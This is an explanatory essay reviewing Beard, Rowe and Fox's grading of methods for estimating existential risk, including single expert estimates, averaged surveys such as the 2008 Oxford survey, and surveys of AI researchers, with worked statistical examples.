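# Expert elicitation and surveys for estimating existential risk: the assessment by Beard, Rowe and Fox

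## What the paper examined and how it rated the methods

An existential hazard is an event that could cause human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a comparable catastrophe. The usual candidates are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Knowing how probable each one is helps people decide which to work on first. A large share of the published probabilities come from expert elicitation, which is any procedure for getting probabilities from people with a claim to know the subject. The term covers both a single scientist writing down a number and a panel that argues over its estimates for several rounds.

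Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed these procedures alongside the alternatives and graded each one. SJ Beard is a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Thomas Rowe lectures in philosophy at King's College London, and James Fox was a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford when *An Anthology of Global Risk* reprinted the paper in 2024. The paper went online in December 2019 but is usually dated 2020, when the journal *Futures* published it. The three wrote for the small institutes and scattered researchers who study existential risk, and thought the field kept repeating figures from badly executed studies when better figures existed.

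### Why nobody can count extinctions

Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who remarked that theories about the end of the world "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Human extinction has never happened, so no one can estimate its probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires.

The historical record can be misleading even about the events that might lead to extinction. Suppose that asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of a century without a strike is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67%. A researcher with a hundred years of data would therefore most likely find no strikes and underestimate the danger. The record also omits any catastrophe that would have wiped out our ancestors, however probable such catastrophes once were, because we would not be here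 to read about it. The literature calls this the anthropic shadow.

What a probability means in this setting depends on which of two notions one has in mind. On the frequentist notion, a probability is the rate at which an event turns up in repeated observations. On the Bayesian notion it is a degree of belief. The assessor begins with a prior, which is a belief held before looking at the evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

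P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, say that humanity dies out this century, and E is a new piece of evidence. In most sciences the choice of prior matters little, because evidence keeps arriving and eventually outweighs it. Evidence about extinction is so sparse that the prior continues to affect the result. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, a working paper that preceded the article, reported that almost everyone in the field accepts the Bayesian notion of probability, though some policymakers in public health still look down on it. The 2020 paper uses the two readings of probability interchangeably, but only the Bayesian one can apply to an opinion about extinction.

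Methods that start from data also depend on judgement. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, and separately the virologist Ron Fouchier, estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza would set off a pandemic. They used the same simple model, multiplying the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it spreads. According to Beard and colleagues, the estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

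### The review and its four criteria

For the working paper, Rowe and Beard searched three existing catalogues of writing on catastrophic risk, followed up the works cited there and asked colleagues. The total for the 2020 paper is slightly uncertain, with 67 claims across 13 kinds of hazard in the reprint's highlights and 66 sources in the body text. A source here is closer to a claim about one hazard than to a publication, since the paper's notes give five separate source numbers to a single survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran at Oxford in 2008.

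Of these sources, 45% (about 30 entries), including every source on AI, relied at least partly on the opinion of the author or of other people, without direct reference to a specific model, dataset or analytical argument. This group probably includes all five entries from the Oxford survey, so one questionnaire likely accounts for about a sixth of it.

The review covers probability but not severity. Beard, Rowe and Fox interpreted "existential risk" very broadly, so some of the figures they collected concern extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and some an event, such as a nuclear war, whose consequences are uncertain. They generally assumed "business as usual", with people working to prevent each hazard about as hard as they did at the time of the estimate.

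Beard and colleagues sorted the methods used in their sources, along with a few not yet applied to these hazards, into ten types. Five are philosophical arguments or models of varying complexity, and the other five draw on opinion. They graded all ten from Very Low to High on four criteria, each with its own questions.

Rigour concerns how well a method uses limited evidence. A rigorous method can take in information and expertise from many perspectives, has a suitable way of turning them into a final judgement, and makes it easy to add new information later. Uncertainty concerns whether assessors can state how confident they are, whether the method tends to ignore or compound sources of doubt, and whether it helps people notice and overcome their biases. A method is accessible if a small research group could carry it out, given the time it takes, the expertise its leader needs and any other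 barriers. Utility covers the method's credibility with scientists and with everyone else, the usefulness of its numbers, and what else people can learn from it about the risk and how to manage it. Beard, Rowe and Fox did not treat the four criteria as equally important, because the right balance depends on what an estimate is for.

### The grades for opinion-based methods

The table shows how Beard and colleagues graded the five methods that draw on opinion. An asterisk marks a grade they were less confident in.

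| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Hazards it had been used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual subjective estimate (one person states a probability) | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low | Existential risk in general, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Aggregated opinion survey (a simple average of separate answers) | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | AI, nuclear war, existential risk in general |
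| Weighted aggregation (some people's answers count for more) | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
| Enhanced solicitation (training, careful questioning or discussion) | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk in general |
| Prediction market (people trade on whether an event will happen) | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | Existential risk in general |

Enhanced solicitation was rated best on every criterion except accessibility, and Beard, Rowe and Fox's main practical advice was that the field should use it more. They suggested AI as a good place to start, because unstructured surveys were so common there. Their support for the method was a little more tentative than the table suggests, since in the text they express extra doubt about three of its grades, including the one for rigour, but the table marks only two with an asterisk. Prediction markets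 have a separate problem, because a bet on human extinction can never pay out.

No method was best overall, and each of the ten received at least one grade of Low or worse. Beard, Rowe and Fox concluded that researchers should choose a method to suit their purpose and resources.

These grades are themselves expert opinion. Beard, Rowe and Fox describe their assessment as informal. They mention that "some evaluators" had rated weighted aggregation slightly more favourably, so several people did the scoring and they did not always agree. The main text does not state how many evaluators there were or how they settled their differences. By the paper's own standards, this process falls some way short of a structured elicitation, so a one-step difference between two methods should not be given much weight.

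### How the grades changed from 2018

An earlier table, in a 2018 working paper by Rowe and Beard, gives different grades from those published about a year and a half later, although the categories do not match exactly. The 2018 table has separate rows for Roger Cooke's "classical" method, which weights experts by their scores on test questions, and for the Delphi technique, in which a panel revises anonymous estimates over several rounds. The 2020 paper puts Cooke's method under weighted aggregation and Delphi under enhanced solicitation.

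| Method in 2018 | Rigour, 2018 | Rigour, 2020 | Uncertainty, 2018 | Uncertainty, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual subjective opinion | Low | Low/Medium | High | Very Low |
| Simple averaging of opinions | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Cooke's classical method | High | Low/Medium | High | Low |
| Delphi technique | High | High/Medium | High | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

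The uncertainty grade for individual opinion changed the most, falling from the top of the scale to the bottom. Much of this must come from a change in what the column covered. In 2018 it covered whether a method could still produce useful results when uncertainty was high, and whether it could identify and measure that uncertainty. One person can always produce a number, so a high grade made some sense for the first criterion. The 2020 definition dropped that criterion and added the question about bias, on which a lone assessor does badly. The other columns changed as well. "Simplicity" became accessibility, and "ease of communicating and using results" became utility, which also includes scientific credibility. Individual opinion went from High for ease of communication to Low for utility.

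New definitions do less to explain why the two tables give opposite answers on whether Cooke's method is rigorous. Both versions of the paper cite evidence that it predicts better than simple averaging, and both warn that it suits existential risk poorly, because nobody can test an expert's record of predicting extinctions. Rowe and Beard seem to have graded the method on its general merits in 2018, while Beard, Rowe and Fox seem to have graded it for use on existential risk in 2020. By then it was also grouped under weighted aggregation, which includes weighting people by their reputation among peers, and the three authors thought such weights had little if any meaning.

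### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, responded in *Futures* in 2020 with *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He called the original paper excellent, and most of his reply extends it. He began with the matter of severity, which the three authors had set aside. The probability of an existential catastrophe from some event, Baum pointed out, is a product:

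P(existential catastrophe) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that an event happens, such as the outbreak of a nuclear war. P2 is the probability that the event, once it has happened, is severe enough to pass the threshold for an existential catastrophe, which here means the collapse of civilisation or worse. To find P2, an analyst draws up a probability distribution for the event's severity and takes the part beyond the threshold. This requires a different kind of study from estimating P1, because the outcome depends on how well the survivors cope. Nobody knows where the threshold lies. For example, it is unclear whether civilisation would recover if every state collapsed and 99% of people died.

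The two factors can differ greatly. In a 2015 report catalogued by Rowe and Beard, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of a nuclear war within a hundred years at 5% counting wars that could start a slide towards collapse, and at 0.005% counting only wars that end in permanent collapse or extinction. In Baum's terms, this makes P2 about one in a thousand. Other entries in the catalogue give only P1. One is a 4% annual chance of an influenza pandemic, based on roughly ten pandemics in 250 years, all of which humanity survived. A reader who finds such a number in a list of existential risk estimates and takes it for a probability of catastrophe will overestimate the risk by a wide margin.

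Baum also argued that a decision only sometimes requires a probability, and that analysts should start from real choices about managing risk. He still thought quantification could be useful, and wrote when announcing the reply that "many decisions could depend on how the risks are quantified". Rowe and Beard had already made part of this argument in the working paper, where they noted that a policymaker setting priorities may only need to know which of two catastrophes is more likely, whereas an insurer needs the actual figure.

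Baum saw an inverse relationship between the ten methods' ease of use and the quality of their results, so that better analysis will generally cost more. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this trade-off but held that the field could easily improve on both counts because there was still "low hanging fruit" to pick. For example, they had noted in the original paper that researchers could set out their reasoning for others to criticise and say how uncertain they were. Neither takes much extra effort, and Beard, Rowe and Fox thought researchers left them out to protect their reputations, because admitting doubt makes a figure look less credible and a visible argument gives critics something to attack. If they are right, much of the poor quality in this literature has little to do with budgets.

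The table of grades allows a rough check of Baum's pattern. Individual estimates are the easiest of the five opinion-based methods and have the worst grade for uncertainty. Surveys and prediction markets are harder and do somewhat better, and enhanced solicitation is harder still and does best. Weighted aggregation is the exception, because it is as hard to carry out as enhanced solicitation but scores below a plain survey on rigour and no higher on anything else. Across all ten methods, none with High accessibility scores above Low/Medium on any other criterion, and every High for rigour, uncertainty or utility belongs to a method that is difficult to use. Difficulty therefore seems necessary for good results but not sufficient. However, the exception rests on a single disputed row. In 2018 Cooke's method had Medium for simplicity and High for rigour, which would have fit Baum's pattern,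 and the lower grade of 2020 is partly a forecast, since the review found no case of weighted aggregation being used on an existential hazard.

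## Asking one person for an estimate

The easiest way to get a probability of catastrophe is to ask somebody who has thought about it. How far to trust the answer depends partly on what the estimate was for. Rowe and Beard distinguished three uses in their 2018 working paper. An estimate made for prediction has to be accurate, because someone will use it to weigh the costs and benefits of a policy. An estimate made for prioritisation only has to put the risks in the right order. An estimate made for coordination has to be a figure that enough people will accept, so that they can get on with other work. It can be a placeholder, or an extreme upper or lower bound if everyone agrees on it. If someone later quotes a placeholder without its purpose, readers can't tell it from a forecast.

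### Rees, Stern and Hellman

The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation would survive to the end of the century. He meant this as a warning. His estimate would include a collapse of civilisation that left many survivors, but Beard and colleagues list him among those who considered the overall probability of human extinction.

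The economist Nicholas Stern needed an estimate for his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, written for the British government, because he had to decide how much weight to give future generations. He thought people matter equally whenever they live, but he allowed for the chance that future people will never exist, which he set at 0.1% a year. Over a century this compounds to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. According to Rowe and Beard, Stern chose the highest rate he thought he could justify, because most of his audience wanted to discount the future more heavily. Read as a forecast, the rate implies that humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years, which is a strong claim to base on a number chosen for an economic model.

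People did read Stern's figure as a forecast. In 2016 a report by the Global Priorities Project, a group working on catastrophic risk, stated that his review "suggested" a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. A full-page quotation in the report called the figure an estimate and added that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, described what followed in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). A critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had only assumed the number, the Project published an erratum, and the magazine corrected its article, though the correction misprinted the figure as .01. Sandman thought the error barely weakened the report's case for precautions, because it had never depended on a valid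 statistic.

Martin Hellman, an engineer who writes about nuclear deterrence, went low on purpose. In 2008 he estimated the annual chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 would end in full-scale nuclear war, by multiplying four factors:

- the rate of events that could start such a crisis (three in 50 years, or 0.06 a year)
- the chance that one of them becomes a crisis of that type (one in three)
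- the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon (0.1 to 0.5)
- the chance that this use leads to full-scale war (0.1 to 0.5)

The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or roughly 2% to 39% a century. In 2011 Hellman put the risk of nuclear war over the next century at 10%. Rowe and Beard describe this as a lower bound for a single route to war, which he chose because more people would accept it. The ranges in their own catalogue would give a lower bound nearer 2%.

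Hellman, who wanted to persuade people, also left the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 off his list of starting events to avoid sounding alarmist. Including them would not change his own result, because the first factor would rise from 3/50 to 5/50 while the second fell from 1/3 to 1/5, leaving the product at 1/50. The omission matters more for a 2013 model by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and a colleague, which predicts the chance of accidental nuclear war and uses Hellman's 0.06 as the upper limit for the annual chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia. With the two missing events, that limit would have been 0.1.

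### Four ways to form an estimate

In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) complained that nobody had used a rigorous method to estimate the risk of human extinction, and they compared seven possible methods. Beard and colleagues discuss four of these as ways for one person to make an estimate.

The simplest method is a holistic judgement, in which the assessor reflects on the evidence and states a probability. Rees's odds are an example. Beard and colleagues also count some much better documented figures as holistic judgements, such as John Halstead's 3.5% for catastrophic climate change, because they come with a lot of evidence but no specific method for turning it into a probability. This seems a little unfair to Halstead, who, by Rowe and Beard's account, combined the chances of various greenhouse gas concentrations with the chance of more than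 10 degrees of warming at each one.

The second method is to break the risk into mutually exclusive threats. For each threat, the assessor estimates the probability that it occurs and the probability that it causes extinction if it does, then multiplies the two. The sum of these products is the total risk. A critic who disagrees about pandemics can then change only that entry. Keeping the threats mutually exclusive is difficult because, as Beard and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper, global catastrophes tend to combine several causes. For example, a war that spreads a pandemic does not fit neatly under either war or pandemics.

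In evidential reasoning, the assessor states how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and leaves the rest uncommitted. In the paper's example, evidence that humans adapt well to environmental change gives 30% support to the claim that humanity will survive the next 1,000 years and 10% to the claim that it will not. The other 60% supports neither. The assessor has to leave prior beliefs out of these figures so that other people can judge each piece of evidence separately.

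A mathematical function then combines the pieces of evidence. Beard and colleagues do not specify one, but a standard choice is Dempster's rule, which multiplies each part of one piece of evidence by each part of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a second, independent piece of evidence about the growing power of weapons gives 10% support to survival and 40% to extinction, and leaves 50% uncommitted.

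| | Weapons: survival 0.1 | Weapons: extinction 0.4 | Weapons: uncommitted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adaptability: survival 0.3** | 0.03 survival | 0.12 conflict | 0.15 survival |
| **Adaptability: extinction 0.1** | 0.01 conflict | 0.04 extinction | 0.05 extinction |
| **Adaptability: uncommitted 0.6** | 0.06 survival | 0.24 extinction | 0.30 uncommitted |

Survival receives 0.24, extinction 0.33, and 0.30 remains uncommitted. The other 0.13 falls in cells where the two pieces of evidence contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by 0.87, which gives about 28% for survival, 38% for extinction and 34% uncommitted. The probability of extinction is therefore between 38% and 72%. This is a range, not the overall probability that Beard and colleagues say combining the evidence returns, and getting a single figure from it takes a further decision about the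 uncommitted part. The rule also works poorly when the evidence conflicts strongly, because the result then depends on the small part that is left.

The last method uses scenarios. The assessor imagines one way humanity could die out, considers how typical it is of all possible futures and of those that end in extinction, and repeats this until no important scenarios seem to be left. The estimate is the share of possible futures that end in extinction. This method keeps attention on the outcome itself, but some research communities disapprove of scenarios, and the stopping point depends heavily on the assessor's imagination.

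Beard and colleagues thought that nobody working on existential risk had yet used the breakdown, evidential reasoning or scenarios well, even though all three involve little more than writing down one's assumptions. Tonn and Stiefel wanted to give the results of every method to a panel of experts, who would then make a holistic judgement. Beard and colleagues disagreed because they feared that this would blur together quite different ways of looking at a risk, and that the extra work would discourage researchers.

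### Biases, and why people ask anyway

A lone assessor has no one to correct the usual errors of judgement. Beard and colleagues single out overconfidence and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. They also refer to a list by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It includes the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. This could push estimates down, because nobody remembers a human extinction, or up, because people have seen so many disaster films. Under the conjunction fallacy, people find a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, although adding detail can never make it more probable. This is an obvious danger for anyone who works from scenarios. Scope neglect is a failure to respond to size, so that a billion deaths feel hardly worse than a million.

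Beard and colleagues think these biases are worse when the estimate is attributed to a named expert. They do not explain why, but a scientist who has published a number has a reason to defend it when the evidence changes.

The expert's name is also much of the appeal. An estimate from one person costs almost nothing and gives others something to argue with. Journalists like a figure they can attach to a famous academic, and Beard and colleagues observed that people often agree more readily with one well-known individual than with a group judgement that includes that individual's view. They were less consistent about policymakers. The 2018 working paper describes policymakers as trusting such estimates less, depending on who makes them, while the 2020 article describes policymakers as receiving them well, especially from a famous source.

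### Making a better estimate

The first step is to state what the number is for. Rowe and Beard wanted every published probability to come with such a statement. It would have helped the Global Priorities Project if Stern had labelled his number "assumed for discounting, not a forecast".

Next, the assessor should explain their reasoning, using one of the structured methods above or a list of the considerations that mattered most. A reader can then replace an assumption without discarding the whole estimate.

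The third step is to practise. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of basic training with free tools can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably. A typical exercise asks questions such as the length of a river, and the person answers each with a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated person's ranges should contain the right answer about 18 times. They would score 16 or fewer about 13% of the time, so that score is only weak evidence of poor calibration, but they would score 12 or fewer only about once in 2,400 attempts.

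If a score only counts how often ranges contain the true answer, anyone can do well by giving absurdly wide ones. A stricter score, where lower is better, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For 90% intervals, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true answer and the nearer end of the range. If the true answer is 1,000, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 200, while a range of 700 to 950 scores 250 plus 20 times 50, or 1,250.

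Calibration training depends on questions with known answers, and there are none about human extinction. It can teach people what being 90% sure feels like on general knowledge questions, but nobody can check whether the skill carries over to events that have never happened.

The fourth step is to report the uncertainty as a range. Beard and colleagues complained that experts prefer to give a precise figure and hedge it with vague language. Barrett, Baum and their colleague, for example, gave a range for the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, 0.001% to 7% with 90% confidence. Rowe and Beard warned, however, that policymakers may take so wide a range as a sign that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk, or may treat the middle of the range as the prediction. They thought it more sensible to take the risk seriously, since an upper limit of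 7% a year is alarming in itself.

Finally, an assessor should keep the probability apart from the confidence behind it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has a fixed vocabulary for probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
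| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

A separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The IPCC could therefore write that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with "medium confidence". Rowe and Beard suggested that an assessor might give a probability for an asteroid catastrophe with high confidence and one for an AI catastrophe with low confidence. The confidence scale would transfer well to existential risk, but the probability terms would be less useful because most natural hazards, and many of the others, would all be rated "exceptionally unlikely".

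Beard and colleagues did not accept concern for reputation as an excuse for skipping these steps. They acknowledged that a public statement might need simplifying, but wanted other researchers to have a full account of the method and uncertainty.

### Later collections of estimates

Michael Aird (2020), who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, started a public database of existential risk estimates. Many of its entries postdate the review by Beard and colleagues, and some of the people who made the estimates were openly uncertain about their figures. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk over the next century at about one in six, and explained that his figures were meant to show the right order of magnitude. He also allowed for the efforts people will make as the dangers grow, and has said that his figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business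 as usual, as Beard and colleagues generally did. James Fodor, a critic of Ord, put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, against Ord's 10%, and said he did so largely to show how far they disagreed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said of his own 10%, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

These remarks are weak evidence against the idea that reputation keeps people from admitting doubt. They still fall well short of the full advice, because a reader who is warned not to take a number seriously doesn't learn whether the true figure might be twice as high or a hundred times as high.

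The database has columns for who made each estimate, when, and what it concerns. The estimate's purpose and the assessor's confidence appear only in the notes, if at all. Aird warned that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures, and that it is often hard to tell exactly what someone was estimating. Definitions vary a great deal. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, mentions one threshold for a global catastrophe of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the death of a tenth of the world's population.

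One copy of the database converts eight figures for total risk into a chance per century and averages them, which gives 18.2%. It leaves out Stern's number, with a note that he never meant it as an estimate. The eight include Rees's even odds on the survival of civilisation, alongside estimates of outright extinction. Without Rees's figure, the average falls to 13.5%.

People in AI safety now call a personal estimate of this sort "p(doom)". The term doesn't specify an outcome or a date, so two people who give different figures may not be disagreeing. A p(doom) on its own also skips all the steps above. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to the weight that the AI safety community places on extinction forecasts when it advises governments. Using forecasts this way requires prediction, the most demanding of Rowe and Beard's three purposes.

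## Surveying many people and averaging their answers

Asking more people is the obvious remedy for one person's biases. Researchers who run an aggregated opinion survey usually publish the median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. Beard and colleagues found that such surveys were the dominant method in work on AI. Rowe and Beard attribute this to the lack of any historical record, the small number of experts and the great uncertainty about what the technology will do.

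### Why averaging can help, and when it fails

One argument for averaging rests on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question, and each voter has the same better than even chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority does worse as the group grows. With voters who are right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right only about 25% of the time.

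The other argument is that people's biases cancel out. One respondent may be too pessimistic and another too optimistic, so their errors offset each other. This only works for errors that differ from person to person. Averaging 100 independent answers cuts the typical size of these errors to a tenth, because they shrink with the square root of the number of people. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. Beard and colleagues warn that large groups often share biases, and cite evidence that a group can predict worse as it grows.

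Both arguments also need independence, meaning that one person's judgement does not influence another's. Researchers often run these surveys at conferences, where the participants have just spent days listening to the same talks. A standard formula shows how much this can cost. If any two people's errors have a correlation of r, then n people are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 respondents are worth about 4.8 independent respondents, and no number of them is ever worth more than five. Beard and colleagues suggest that people could answer remotely on an anonymous platform, but doubt that this would be enough in a field where everyone knows everyone else.

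The jury theorem is also difficult to apply to a probability because it is about votes between two options. A median resembles a majority vote in one way, since a median above 1% means that more than half of the respondents put the risk above 1%. The theorem would therefore support the median if each respondent were more likely than not to judge correctly whether the risk is above any given threshold. Francis Galton, whose 1907 article on the wisdom of crowds Beard and colleagues cite, could check a crowd's guesses of the weight of an ox because somebody weighed it. Nobody can check a probability of extinction this way, since humanity's survival to 2100 would be compatible with an estimate of 1% and with an estimate of 19%.

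### The Oxford survey of 2008

The second of those figures comes from the best-known survey of this kind. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal questionnaire that circulated among participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, held from 17 to 20 July 2008. It asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were the medians:

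| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
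| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall risk of extinction | – | – | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people received the questionnaire or how many answered it. They advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". For example, they left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. This could change the median considerably. If seven people answered 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 20%, and three others left a blank because they thought the event impossible, the published median would be 5%, but counting the blanks as zeros would lower it to 2.5%.

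Sandberg and Bostrom also mentioned the availability heuristic, optimism and pessimism, and unpacking bias, which is the tendency to give a higher total for a risk when its parts are listed separately than when one question covers it as a whole. The survey's eight extinction medians add up to about 17.6%, slightly less than the 19% for extinction overall, but this doesn't rule out unpacking bias because the categories overlap and are incomplete. A nuclear war is also a war, and a war could involve nanotechnology weapons or an engineered pandemic, so the sum counts some risks twice. The list also omits hazards that respondents wrote in themselves, such as climate disasters, asteroids and a totalitarian world government.

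Even with a perfect list of hazards, the comparison would fail because the medians for individual hazards need not sum to the median total. Suppose three people each give 10% to a different one of three hazards and zero to the other two. Every hazard has a median of 0%, yet each person's total is 10%. If each person instead gives 5% to two hazards and zero to a different third one, every hazard has a median of 5%. The medians then sum to 15%, although each person's total is still 10% and nobody in either example is inconsistent. To find out whether unpacking bias occurred in Oxford, one would have to compare each respondent's overall figure with the sum of that person's own answers. The published medians don't allow this, and the report's plots of individual answers treat each question separately.

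Medians do not multiply either, as Beard and colleagues point out. They give the case of a group that estimates the chance of someone developing superintelligence, and then the chance that it leads to extinction if so. Three invented respondents are enough to show the problem:

| | Superintelligence is developed | Extinction, if it is developed | Both (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
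| Respondent B | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Respondent C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| **Median** | **0.5** | **0.1** | **0.09** |

Multiplying the two medians gives 5%, but multiplying each respondent's two answers and then taking the median gives 9%. Means have the same problem, since they multiply to 17% while the mean of the products is about 6%. The sum of the means does equal the mean of the sums, provided that everyone answers every question.

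The same problem arises in using the Oxford table to estimate Baum's second factor, the chance that an event becomes an existential catastrophe once it has happened. Dividing the extinction column by the column for a billion deaths gives 1% for natural pandemics, 10% for nuclear war and 100% for AI. But the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the participants' individual ratios, so the participants need not have believed that an AI capable of killing a billion people would certainly kill everyone.

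### How other researchers used the Oxford figures

Later work reused Sandberg and Bostrom's numbers despite their cautions. Beard, Rowe and Fox's review includes them in five entries. Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, *Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation*, also used the Oxford survey, as the only source for both of its estimates for "unknown consequences", a category for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The report estimates a 5% chance that such an event will occur within 100 years and be capable of starting a slide towards collapse, and a 0.1% chance that one will end in permanent collapse or extinction.

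The survey has no figures for unknown risks because it did not ask about them, although a few respondents included unknowable risks when invited to add others. Subtracting the eight medians from the overall 19% leaves 1.4%, which matches neither number, and medians should not be subtracted this way. Pamlin and Armstrong described the estimates for this category as best guesses that give a preliminary order of magnitude.

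They also listed the survey among their sources for synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI, but some of their figures for these risks are much lower than the survey's. They gave nanotechnology a 0.01% chance of causing permanent collapse or extinction, whereas the Oxford median for extinction by nanotechnology weapons alone was 5%, or 500 times as high. They also gave synthetic biology 0.01%, against 2% in Oxford for extinction by an engineered pandemic. Because their category includes collapse as well as extinction, their figures should, if anything, have been higher. Beard and colleagues complained that the report had no transparent method for arriving at its probabilities, and these gaps support that complaint.

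The survey had more influence on the results of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), which estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of extinction from disease. They used three models of that risk. The first was the pair of Oxford medians for pandemics, 0.05% for a natural one and 2% for an engineered one. They called these estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable", partly because nobody had trained the respondents in calibration or corrected for response bias. The other two models used risk assessments of laboratory research and the historical distribution of deaths from terrorism and war.

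Their formula divides the cost of a programme by the life-years it can be expected to save:

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost, which they set at $250 billion for a century of better health systems around the world. N is the expected number of extinction events in that century, and L is the number of life-years lost in each one (10^16, counting future generations). R is the share of the risk that the programme removes, which they assumed to be 1%. With the Oxford figures for N, saving a life-year costs between $0.125 and $5. The laboratory model gives $31 to $1,600, and the historical model gives $18 to $50.

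All three results are far below the millions of dollars per life-year that Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated for preventing small biological attacks, so their main conclusion does not depend on the survey. But the survey does affect a more practical conclusion, about whether the programme can compete with ordinary health care. When they discounted future benefits at 5% a year, as a government might, the cost per life-year was $1,300 to $52,000 with the Oxford figures, and at least $190,000 with either of the other models. They took $100,000 as the usual limit for reasonable health spending in rich countries, so at this discount rate the programme meets that limit only with the figures from the informal conference survey.

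### Surveys of AI researchers

Later surveys about AI were larger. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, including people who had attended conferences on the theory and risks of AI. According to Rowe and Beard, 170 of the 550 people contacted replied. Respondents had to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The mean for the worst outcome was 18%. This is not directly comparable with the Oxford figure of 5%, which is a median, and it does not account for doubt about whether such machines will ever exist.

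In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and received 352 responses. The median probability given for an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5%. Beard and colleagues criticised many surveys in this field for paying little attention to the diversity of their participants, to statistical rigour or to uncertainty, and called this one "the honourable exception". They thought that small research groups often could not afford a survey as good. They also suspected that these groups had little incentive to try, because audiences seem to respond at least as well to an overconfident result from a handful of experts.

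Grace's group repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those the group contacted. To find out how far "extremely bad" meant extinction, the group gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

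| What would cause it | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

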